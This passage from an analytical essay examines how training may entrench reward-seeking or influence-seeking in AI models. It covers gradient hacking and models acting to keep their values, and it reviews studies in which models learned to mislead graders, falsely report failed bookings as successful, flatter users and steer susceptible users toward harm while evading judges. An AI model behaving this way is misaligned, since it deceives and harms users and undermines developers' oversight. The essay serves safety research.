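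Reward-seeking therefore competes with task-specific habits. Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts and earns 0.6 when it does, compared with 0.4 otherwise. The gap favours reward-seeking, but p grows at a rate of only 0.002 at first, while the task-specific habits get 99% of the practice. If those habits improve quickly, they close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can win if the gap is large and the habits are slow to improve. It can also win without an initial gap if it improves fast enough with practice to overtake them, which the post calls an advantage in learnability.

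Training on more kinds of task favors reward-seeking over narrow habits, because more of what is learned on one task transfers to others. Learning to look for a grader's preferences helps on many tasks, unlike learning the quirks of one test suite. Suppose 20% of each improvement in reward-seeking carries over to every other task, compared with 1% for a narrow habit. With fifty tasks, reward-seeking would improve 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times as fast as it would on one task, while narrow habits would improve only about 1.5 times as fast.

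In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to become dominant. The relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. More varied training can therefore make up for a low starting frequency. In the single-task equation, only higher reward and long training can do that.

The result depends on many assumptions:

- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and one number per task describes how likely it is.
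- Both approaches can eventually earn the highest possible reward.
- Getting better at a task through habits doesn't make reward-seeking more effective there, or the reverse.
- The benefits of transfer from different tasks simply add up.
- The model trains on all the tasks at once, not in order of difficulty.
- In the simulations with varied tasks, reward-seeking has a higher average reward at the start and transfers at least as well as the habits do.

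The post calls several of these unrealistic. For example, an agent that reasons about its grader still has to write the code, so its debugging habits should help it too. Allowing for this would make reward-seeking more likely to win. But a commenter argued that if reward-seeking depends on the local skill for every task, the model might do better to improve that skill and skip the extra reasoning. Nobody has yet measured skill gaps, learnability and transfer in a language model and checked whether the equations predict what it learns.

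### When the feedback helps influence-seeking

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which isn't specific to reward-seeking. Another commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks. A habit of working out what the user wants and doing it transfers well too. If the tests and graders reward exactly that habit, varied training should favor the intended motive over narrow tricks for the same reason that it could favor reward-seeking.

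According to the post, its equations could also describe power-seeking that helps an agent across enough of its training. To win this way, influence-seeking would have to beat reward-seeking as well as the narrow habits. That looks difficult in ordinary training, where influence-seekers and reward-seekers behave alike, so the influence-seeker's skill gap over the reward-seeker is zero at best. The two should also transfer about equally well, since both rely on knowing what graders reward.

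If influence-seeking and reward-seeking earn the same reward, the softmax rule favours whichever the model shows more often when training begins. An influence-seeking pattern that appears in one attempt in a thousand would then lose ground to reward-seeking that appears in one in a hundred. Both would lose ground to a helpful motive that appears in one in ten, wherever honest work scores just as well. To overtake these motives, influence-seeking would have to earn more reward than they do in some part of training.

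## Whether a circuit or learned value can entrench itself

So far, a head start has meant that a model tries one option more often than another. A circuit, a group of weights that together do some job, can also benefit from a head start, because how fast gradient descent changes one part of it depends on how strong the other parts already are. This holds even in pretraining, where the model makes no attempts of its own.

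### The race between pathways

Take the simplest possible circuit, in which the network multiplies an input by a weight a and then by a weight b. The strength of this path is ab. If the right answer is the input itself, the strength should be 1, and gradient descent on the squared error gives

change in a = b(1 − ab)

change in b = a(1 − ab)

Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight and to the remaining error. Before multiplying by the step size, each update is about 0.01 when both weights are 0.01, and 0.375 when both are 0.5. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up as the path gets stronger, and stops when no error remains.

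When two such paths do the same job in parallel and their outputs are added, both grow at the same percentage rate, so a path that starts four times as strong as the other ends four times as strong. When each path has three weights, each weight's update depends on the product of the other two, and the stronger path's lead widens. For example, if the weights all start at 0.1 in one path and 0.05 in the other, the first path starts 8 times as strong and ends about 1,300 times as strong.

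A difference in speed has a similar effect even with two weights. Suppose both paths start with a strength of 0.0001, but the gradients in one are twice as large. By the time the network has learned the task, the faster path accounts for 99% of their combined strength. If both start at 0.1 instead, it accounts for only 73%, because the slower path has less time to fall behind.

Part of a network can learn faster when many input-output pairs share it. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied this effect in networks built from linear layers with switches that turn parts on or off for each input. Suppose a network has to connect ten kinds of input to ten kinds of output, which makes 100 routes. It could use a separate path for each route or send them all through one shared hidden layer. If the weights are the same, the paper's equations show that the shared hidden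 layer gets gradients 100 times as large as a dedicated one would, and the layers on either side get gradients 10 times as large. When several solutions coexist in a network, the one that shares the most learns fastest and takes over the task.

The networks form a shared representation only if their starting weights are small. With large starting weights, they still learned the routes they trained on but couldn't handle new combinations of input and output. In experiments with altered images, sharing became reliable once training covered about 40% of the combinations.

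*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For each of these networks, there is a network of switched linear layers that gives the same outputs throughout training. For one task with four examples, the researchers worked out two candidate solutions, one that drew a straight boundary through the data and a more complicated one that treated each example separately. The ReLU network behaved like whichever candidate learned faster. Over part of the range they tested, the more complicated solution learned faster, even though a straight boundary would have sorted the data perfectly.

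In a larger task with several contexts, the ReLU networks tended to learn units that they could reuse across contexts rather than a separate module for each. Adding contexts or layers strengthened this tendency. The tasks are still tiny, and the theory assumes that the weights line up with the main patterns in the data, so it can't predict which circuits will dominate in a language model. It does suggest that a circuit grows stronger by being useful in many contexts, much as varied training may strengthen a general motive. An influence-seeking circuit would have to be that useful, and it might not be separate enough from the rest of the network to grow stronger while the rest weakens.

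### How an early winner starves its rivals

When one circuit learns faster than another, the slower one has less left to learn. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed that frequent features can hinder the learning of rarer ones.

A network might be trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass. With the usual error measure, the learning signal from each photograph is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. At first p is 0.5, so the signal is 0.5. Once the network has learned to use grass as a cue, p may be 0.99 on most photographs and the signal 0.01. The animal's shape is just as informative as before, but the network now learns it from those photographs at a fiftieth of the speed.

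*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for a simplified network with two features whose learning is coupled. Making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. In one example, the paper trains a network to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a vertical line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical direction almost completely. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard ways of preventing overfitting didn't help.

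A penalty on large outputs, which the paper calls spectral decoupling, did help. It keeps the network from becoming so confident through one feature that it stops learning from the others. But if the dominant feature is the right one, starving the others can help by preventing the network from learning noise.

A trick that passes every test could entrench itself in the same way. Once all of a coding agent's attempts earn full reward, the agent gets no signal that would teach it to repair the code properly. Starvation entrenches whatever the model learned first, but only until the training data contains a case where that fails. A photograph of a cow on sand might give p = 0.1 and a signal of 0.9, and a hidden test that the trick fails would have a similar effect.

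### Experts that attract their own training

Many large language models contain a component in which influence can reinforce itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) describes how, without correction, the experts that do best on the first few examples get higher scores from the router, so they receive more examples, train more and get higher scores again. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports the same effect and calls the imbalance "self-reinforcing". Recent models still have this problem. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers without added mechanisms usually send tokens, and therefore gradients, to only a small subset of the experts.

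*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) explains how a router and an expert come to fit each other. When a token goes to an expert, gradient descent adjusts both the expert's input weights and the router's weights for that expert along the direction of the token's internal representation. Experts that the router didn't choose learn nothing from that token. Over time, both sets of weights accumulate a record of the tokens the expert has processed, so a similar token will tend to get a high score from the router and a strong response from the expert. In three existing models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, higher router scores were correlated with stronger responses inside the chosen experts.

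Engineers have two common ways to break the loop. One is to add a penalty to the training error:

penalty = N × the sum of f_i × P_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally busy experts, the penalty is 1. If f_i and P_i are both 0.7 for one expert and 0.1 for each of the others, the penalty is 2.08. Gradient descent on this penalty pushes the router to spread tokens more evenly, but a heavy penalty can harm the main task, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) points out.

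The other method adjusts each expert's bias, a number the system adds to that expert's score when choosing among experts. After each batch of training examples, the method slightly lowers the bias for overloaded experts and slightly raises it for underloaded ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that every expert's load eventually comes within a narrow band around the target and stays there. With 64 experts, the band extends 63 tokens on either side.

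Unlike the bias, the penalty has the side effect of changing the router's weights for every expert on every token, including experts that didn't process the token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models, each with a billion weights, that differed only in the balancing method. On a scale where 1 means that two experts' router weights point in the same direction, the average similarity was about 0.6 with the penalty and between 0.13 and 0.32 with the bias. So the penalty makes it harder for the router to distinguish between experts. Some of the feedback is useful because it also leads experts to specialise.

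Expert imbalance shows that a part of a network can gain influence because it already has influence. Developers can easily correct this when they can count the inputs each part receives. Nobody has a comparable count for a motive, which may depend on weights spread across the whole network.

### Demons in imperfect search

Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) claims that a search process can give rise to structures that steer it for their own benefit. He imagines a ball rolling down a hilly landscape. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a steep drop on the far side of a bump doesn't affect it. When two bumps push the ball in different directions, it continues alongside the one that pushes more effectively. If bumps that steer the ball well tend to keep steering it, the ball will meet increasingly effective barriers, until they confine it to a long, nearly flat path.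 Wentworth calls these barriers demons.

His real examples come from outside machine learning. Some genes bias the process that decides which genes a parent passes on. Normally, a gene with one copy in a parent has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring. A gene that raises this to 90% can spread while it is rare even if its carriers have 20% fewer offspring, because 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5. Similarly, managers may choose actions that make them look good, including changes to how the company evaluates managers, and so weaken the link between looking good and making a profit.

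Readers asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum, a dip where gradient descent gets stuck because every small step leads uphill. Wentworth replied that a demon requires competition, meaning that the search has to compare barriers systematically and keep the ones that steer best, rather than stop at the first dip it meets. He didn't know what properties of a landscape would cause this. The Alignment Newsletter adds that a demon doesn't have to be an optimizer itself, unlike the planners in Christiano's argument.

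Also in 2020, a programmer tested the idea in a simulation called Tessellating Hills. Gradient descent had to minimise

loss = −x₀ + ε × the sum of x_j × h_j(x)

The first term rewards movement along one direction, x₀. Each h_j is a repeating pattern of random hills that gets stronger the farther the search has moved along that pattern's axis, x_j. The hills were shallow at first because the factor ε was only 0.0025. But a pattern that happened to deflect the search along its own axis would grow, and then deflect the search more.

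With 16 of these extra axes, x₀ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself and grew rapidly. By about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley, and x₀ had almost stopped rising.

The simulation shows that gradient descent can produce this kind of feedback, but the programmer built the feedback into the landscape and agreed that the model was contrived. It also may not show selection, since a reader who reproduced the effect with a single extra axis suggested that the search gets caught on the first suitable ridge, without ridges competing. Another reader ran it with 1,000 axes and got a different-looking result. He thought the search was probably heading for a minimum, while a critic of the argument took the run as weak evidence that demons become rarer as dimensions increase. A language model has billions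 of dimensions, and a barrier is less likely to block all of them.

A training run also differs from the ball in that developers can restore an earlier copy of the weights, change the step size or start again. A demon in training could waste their time and money, but it couldn't trap them the way a harmful gene can trap a species.

### Values that lead to their own reinforcement

In a fixed landscape, a pattern can affect only the path that training takes. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions also affect the data, and shard theory makes this part of how values form. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, an AI research centre in Berkeley, describes a value as an influence on decisions that reward builds up and that becomes active in certain contexts. For example, someone tells a joke and finds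 a friend's smile rewarding. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and with repetition the person comes to value friendship. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to artificial systems that learn from reward.

A learned value, or shard, can sustain itself. A person who values friendship spends more time with friends, which leads to more smiles and strengthens the value. Similarly, a coding agent that favors writing tests may write many of them early in an attempt. It then works in code full of tests, where its testing habits are useful and earn reward, and it gets little practice at reasoning from the specification.

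This loop can run without the agent thinking about its own future, but it depends on reward. If writing tests uses up steps that the agent needs for the repair, training will weaken the habit. Developers also choose the tasks in most training, so the agent can influence what happens within each task but not which bug report it gets next.

Developers also now often alternate between training objectives. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a 2026 post, offers a best guess about the effects. Structure that helps under every objective should persist. If the objectives conflict and the model can't distinguish them, each phase partly overwrites the last. If it can distinguish them, it may keep separate strategies and switch between them. This last case suggests that a value could persist if it is inactive during the phases that would penalise it. Those phases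 wouldn't reinforce the value but might weaken it only a little, as with an expert that the router doesn't select.

### Whether a model could steer its own updates

A person can also protect a value on purpose, for example by avoiding casinos to keep from becoming a gambler. The equivalent in a model is gradient hacking, where a model influences its own training updates to preserve or promote its goals.

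Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an early example in 2019 of how a model might protect its goal from training, though he no longer endorses it. The model would check whether its goal was intact and perform terribly if it wasn't, so that any change to the goal would raise the error. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* explains that this fails because gradient descent uses only the slope of the error at the current weights. If raising a weight slightly increases the error, lowering it slightly must reduce the error, so the model can't make both changes raise it. Only a slope of zero keeps the weight where it is, and a large increase in error farther away doesn't affect the slope.

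That is correct for a single update, but a steep penalty can still affect the next one. Suppose the error is −d + kd², where d is how far the goal weight has moved and k is the strength of the penalty. At d = 0 the slope is −1 whatever k is, so the weight starts to move. If k is 50, the slope reaches zero at d = 0.01, and the weight stops there, so the penalty has held the goal almost in place.

However, *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) mainly objects that gradient descent adjusts the penalty as well. Each update simultaneously changes every weight that affects the error, including the weights that represent the hidden goal, those that carry out the sabotage and those that connect the sabotage to the output. Good performance in the past, or the prospect of it later, doesn't protect these weights either, because gradient descent doesn't take it into account.

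In the example, the slope with respect to k is d², or 0.0001, so gradient descent weakens the penalty, but 10,000 times more slowly than it would move an unprotected weight. The objection is right that a penalty can't last forever under ideal gradient descent, but the penalty may still be there when the developers stop training. Still, an actual model would need some way to detect small changes in its own weights, and nothing in ordinary training obviously provides one.

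Real training also departs from the ideal, as *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* acknowledges. Developers cap very large updates, average updates over many examples and sometimes block gradients from reaching part of a network. Some regions of the loss landscape are so flat that a harmful circuit could persist there for a whole training run. *Genes did misalignment first* predicts that gradient hacking will be more common where part of a model is shielded from updates, or where changing that part raises the error. Developers can see most of these weak points, because they know where they have blocked gradients and can check which updates they keep capping. They would find it harder to spot sabotage that cancels out across a batch of examples.

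The objection has much less force in reinforcement learning. Gradient descent can still change every weight, but only in response to the attempts that the model makes. Suppose an agent would earn more by behaving in a way that conflicts with its goal, and it tries that behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. A training run of 5,000 attempts would more likely than not contain no example of it. The agent doesn't have to protect its weights from updates, because it avoids producing the examples that would change them. Developers can get around this by training the model to imitate examples from other sources, which it doesn't control.

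Researchers have observed language models acting to keep training from changing their values, so the motive for gradient hacking is not purely hypothetical.

### What requires a pattern to represent its own survival

Deliberate gradient hacking requires the model to represent a goal, expect training to change that goal, and work out which behaviour would prevent the change. Avoiding a situation to protect a value requires much the same. A scheming model might meet these conditions, but it would also have to give up reward whenever protecting its goal conflicted with doing the task. Training would then tend to favour any less protective behaviour that the model also tried.

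Pathways, features and experts don't need such a representation. Two weights in a row are enough for the first kind of feedback, and an expert can attract tokens because it has processed similar ones before. A learned preference for writing tests doesn't need one either, nor do demons, if they occur in real training. These mechanisms are good evidence that learning systems amplify existing advantages, but they would entrench a helpful motive as readily as an influence-seeking one.

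Training could entrench an influence-seeking pattern before the model was able to represent the pattern's survival or plan for it, if the pattern formed early, shared weights with useful skills and rarely caused errors. If the model later became capable of planning, it might start to protect a goal that had until then persisted without protection.

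## When training rewards influence over the people who grade it

When people supply the reward, a model can affect its own training without protecting its weights, because its answers can change how those people grade. For example, chatbot users press thumbs up or thumbs down, and the developer trains the next version to earn more thumbs up. The new version's answers then shape what users believe, how much they trust the chatbot and what they will approve of next time.

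Paid graders can be part of the same loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of answers, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model that imitates people well will also copy their weaknesses, such as a tendency to favour confident prose.

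### When changing the rater pays more than improving the work

Most training treats the rater as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead write the reward at each step as

reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation, a is the AI's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the rater's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can change θ as well as the situation. An AI can therefore earn more by doing better work, or by moving θ to a value at which the same work scores higher.

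Suppose a user rates ten answers in a row, and each rating is the answer's quality plus her trust in the assistant. Quality is normally 6 and trust starts at 0. With each answer, the assistant can either check its work, which raises that answer's quality to 7, or flatter the user, which adds 0.5 to her trust in every later rating. On the first answer, checking gains 1 point and flattery gains 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Flattery gains more until the eighth answer, where the two are equal.

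| Strategy | Total reward | Total quality |
|---|---|---|
| Check all ten answers | 70 | 70 |
| Flatter for seven answers, then check three | 84 | 63 |

Flattery raises the reward by 20% and lowers the quality of the work by 10%. If training counted only the rating for the current answer, checking would always earn more reward in this example. But flattery can also affect the user before she rates the answer. If reading the praise raised her trust by 2 points, flattery would earn more than checking even on a single rating.

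Carroll and colleagues give a starker example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. The AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so it breaks even over two steps. Over any longer period, an AI that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will turn him into a believer and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general version for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't go back after changing. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, causing the change is the best policy over a long enough period.

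Training over shorter periods isn't a reliable fix. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender trained over a short period will choose it, while one trained over a longer period may not. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight possible objectives for the AI and found a flaw in each. An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences will keep him a believer if he starts as one, and will pull him back if he recovers. An AI that serves his final opinion is free to shape that opinion, and ordinary RLHF comes close to this because people rate an answer after reading it. A stricter rule allows influence only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to having no AI, which in his case would prevent the AI from doing anything.

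### How a short-sighted learner can invest in the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a system trained only on immediate reward will ignore the long-term benefits of changing people, as developers might hope. They call the changes a system causes in its own future inputs auto-induced distributional shift. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system would score better by acting on it but doesn't learn to, and "revealed" if a change in the training method brings the behaviour out.

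In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating cost it 0.5 points immediately and added 1 point to its next reward. A learner that counted only the current reward should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward hadn't changed and each learner's own training still counted only the current reward. Learners that happened to cooperate earned higher rewards later, so they were more likely to be copied.

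Each of these learners consisted of a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. The learners couldn't represent the future or anything else, yet selection led them to give up reward now for more reward later. A system can therefore act as if it were investing in future influence without having that aim.

Selection among learners had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where articles changed users' interests and drove some users away. Selection made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers built the articles' effects on users into the simulation, so it can't show how strong those effects are in real life.

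One attempted remedy was to rotate the learners through different copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next learner. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in most of the simple tests, but it didn't work in the news simulation.

Ordinary chatbot training may have a similar safeguard. Suppose flattery today makes a user add half a point to every rating next month. If the developer then compares four answers to the same request, all four gain half a point and so does their average. Each answer's rating relative to the average stays the same, so training doesn't strengthen the flattery that caused the increase. Training can still strengthen influence that raises ratings within the same conversation. Slower influence is strengthened only if there is another level of selection, such as a company that tests several versions for weeks and keeps the one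 that users return to most.

### Convincing without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes models better at fooling real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Paid evaluators then judged the models' answers from before and after training on 250 questions in each task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

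After the model was trained, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for its story answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for its programs, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators accepted wrong programs 47.9% of the time, up from 29.6%. With one reward model, they accepted wrong story answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%.

Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators thought of.

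The story results now look much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model being trained received versions cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Neither the model nor its grader could tell which answers were right, so training could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. The original study's first author told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that earlier research had also withheld the full story from human judges, but those judges had other help.

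Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the stories from the newer model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, so the programming result is still some evidence. However, the training in that experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged cramped code.

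The account of what happens when graders know too little is still plausible, and there is some support for giving them more information. The corrected run gave the full story to both the model and its grader, so we can't tell how much the better-informed grader contributed. But Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect when they rewarded true correctness. Their models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

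### Finding the users who can be swayed

Extra information does little to help a user who knows all the relevant facts and simply wants approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated such users with other language models. They trained a small Llama model on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political discussions. The model behaved well in almost all cases at first but learned harmful behaviour within a few training rounds.

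In the booking task, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea anyway.

In the therapy task, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Background notes included hints about whether each user was easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because it could tell the two kinds of user apart, it could gain approval from the susceptible users without losing it from the rest. Reinforcement learning had similarly taught a model to use different methods for different arithmetic puzzles.

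Rare behaviour of this kind is hard to catch. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the data.

The researchers also used another language model, whose judgments didn't depend on the user's approval, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them. The judge often failed to flag this as harmful, so the value of an independent reward depends on how well the judge can detect the subtler methods that remain.

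The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful answers would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows how training can respond to susceptible users, but it doesn't measure how common such users are.

### The GPT-4o update and what real users reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had started to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

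User approval then influenced the decision to release the model. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The release check therefore wasn't independent of training, because the same bias could favour the model in both. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much of the problem came from user ratings alone.

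In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Collecting feedback later helps when the user learns the facts in the meantime, as a traveller does on arriving at the airport without a ticket. It helps much less when the model has changed what the user wants. A user who has come to believe conspiracy theories, for example, will still give them a thumbs up a year later.

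Sycophancy also earns better ratings in controlled experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also ran three experiments in which 2,405 participants read or received either sycophantic or critical answers about personal conflicts. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

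Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that varied only the AI's behaviour or style, they also trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Telling people that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't make it less persuasive, so a warning label is unlikely to solve the problem.

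These ratings don't prove that the AI had changed its raters, as the flatterer did in the numerical example. Sycophancy may instead exploit a liking for agreement that people already had. Higher trust after the conversation is better evidence of a change, but the researchers didn't test whether it led people to rate later answers more generously. They also measured people's intentions after short exchanges, not how they later treated their friends or partners.

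Evidence from actual use points the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some cases the harm seems to have happened, as when users sent personal messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

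In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs up more often than average. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Replacing user ratings with a reward model therefore doesn't guarantee independent grading, especially if the reward model learned from similar short-term preferences.

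### Competing for an audience

Customers and voters can also act as graders. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated audience members chose between them. They then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of each version.

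Another language model checked the results for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
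| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model made up a silicone material for a watch case. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell. Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though its sales pitches hardly became more successful. In the one case the researchers tested with people, the improvement in persuasion carried over, and human judges preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time.

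The experiment is evidence that training for approval can reward false claims. It doesn't test whether models learn to make an audience easier to please, because the members of the simulated audience chose between messages without changing in any lasting way.

### Rewarded influence and influence-seeking

A model may flatter its raters because it seeks influence, or simply because training rewarded flattery, just as the coding agent learned to special-case tests. We can't tell which from the sycophancy alone.

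Experiments by Williams and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence that models can learn more than a narrow habit from this training. Harmful behaviour learned in one task carried over to related tasks and often to quite different ones. When a trained therapy model could reason privately before answering, it often considered manipulating or deceiving the user, usually claiming this was for the user's own good. In rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive.

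This reasoning may not have caused the answers. The researchers hadn't used written reasoning during training, and they thought the model was largely finding justifications for behaviour that reward had already taught it. Even if the reasoning did cause the answers, manipulating a user to win her approval in the current conversation looks more like reward-seeking than influence-seeking. An influence-seeker should sometimes accept a worse rating now for more influence later. The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was unstable and didn't noticeably increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. If a model did make that trade, the single-number learners that cooperated would still be a reason not to infer an aim from the trade alone.

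Developers could adapt Mallen's honest tests to this setting. They could truthfully tell a model that they will replace it with a different assistant for any user who rates it highly, then see whether the model starts to avoid high ratings. None of these studies ran such a test, so their evidence for influence-seeking in general is weak.

If graders are easily swayed, training could favor influence-seeking over an honest motive. But a model that seeks reward would earn the same ratings as one that seeks influence. Influence-seeking would gain an edge over reward-seeking only if something also rewarded slower changes in users, such as a company choosing between models by how much users still depend on them months later.

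## How dispositions pass to successor models through training data

The party officials Michels described held on to power partly because they controlled the party's newspapers. A language model has a comparable means of influence when it writes or rates its successor's training data. A disposition in the older model can then shape the newer one, even if developers discard the older model's weights.

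Models supply data to later models in several ways. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher, either by copying the teacher's text or by matching the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Developers also ask models to write synthetic examples, such as worked problems and sample conversations. Models may rate or rank answers, so that their preferences become the next model's reward. People also publish AI-written text on the web, and developers collect it for pretraining, so a chain of models can form without anyone intending it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a chain a lineage.

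### A growth factor for each generation

Let x_n be the strength of a trait in generation n, such as the percentage of a model's answers that show it. The simplest model of a lineage multiplies the strength by the same factor at every step:

x_(n+1) = a × x_n

The trait grows if a is above 1 and fades if a is below 1. Starting from 10%, three generations look like this:

| Generation | a = 1.3 | a = 0.7 |
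|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 3.4% |

By the tenth generation, the growing trait would appear in 138% of answers, so a can't stay at 1.3 forever.

Perfect copying gives a = 1, so a trait grows only if something favors it. For example, developers might be 1.5 times as likely to keep an answer that shows the trait as one that doesn't. If 10% of the original answers showed the trait, 14.3% of those in the training data would. If the next model then showed the trait at only 80% of its rate in the training data, the trait would appear in 11.4% of that model's answers, and a would be 1.14. Without the developers' preference, a would be 0.8.

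### When the trait is visible in the text

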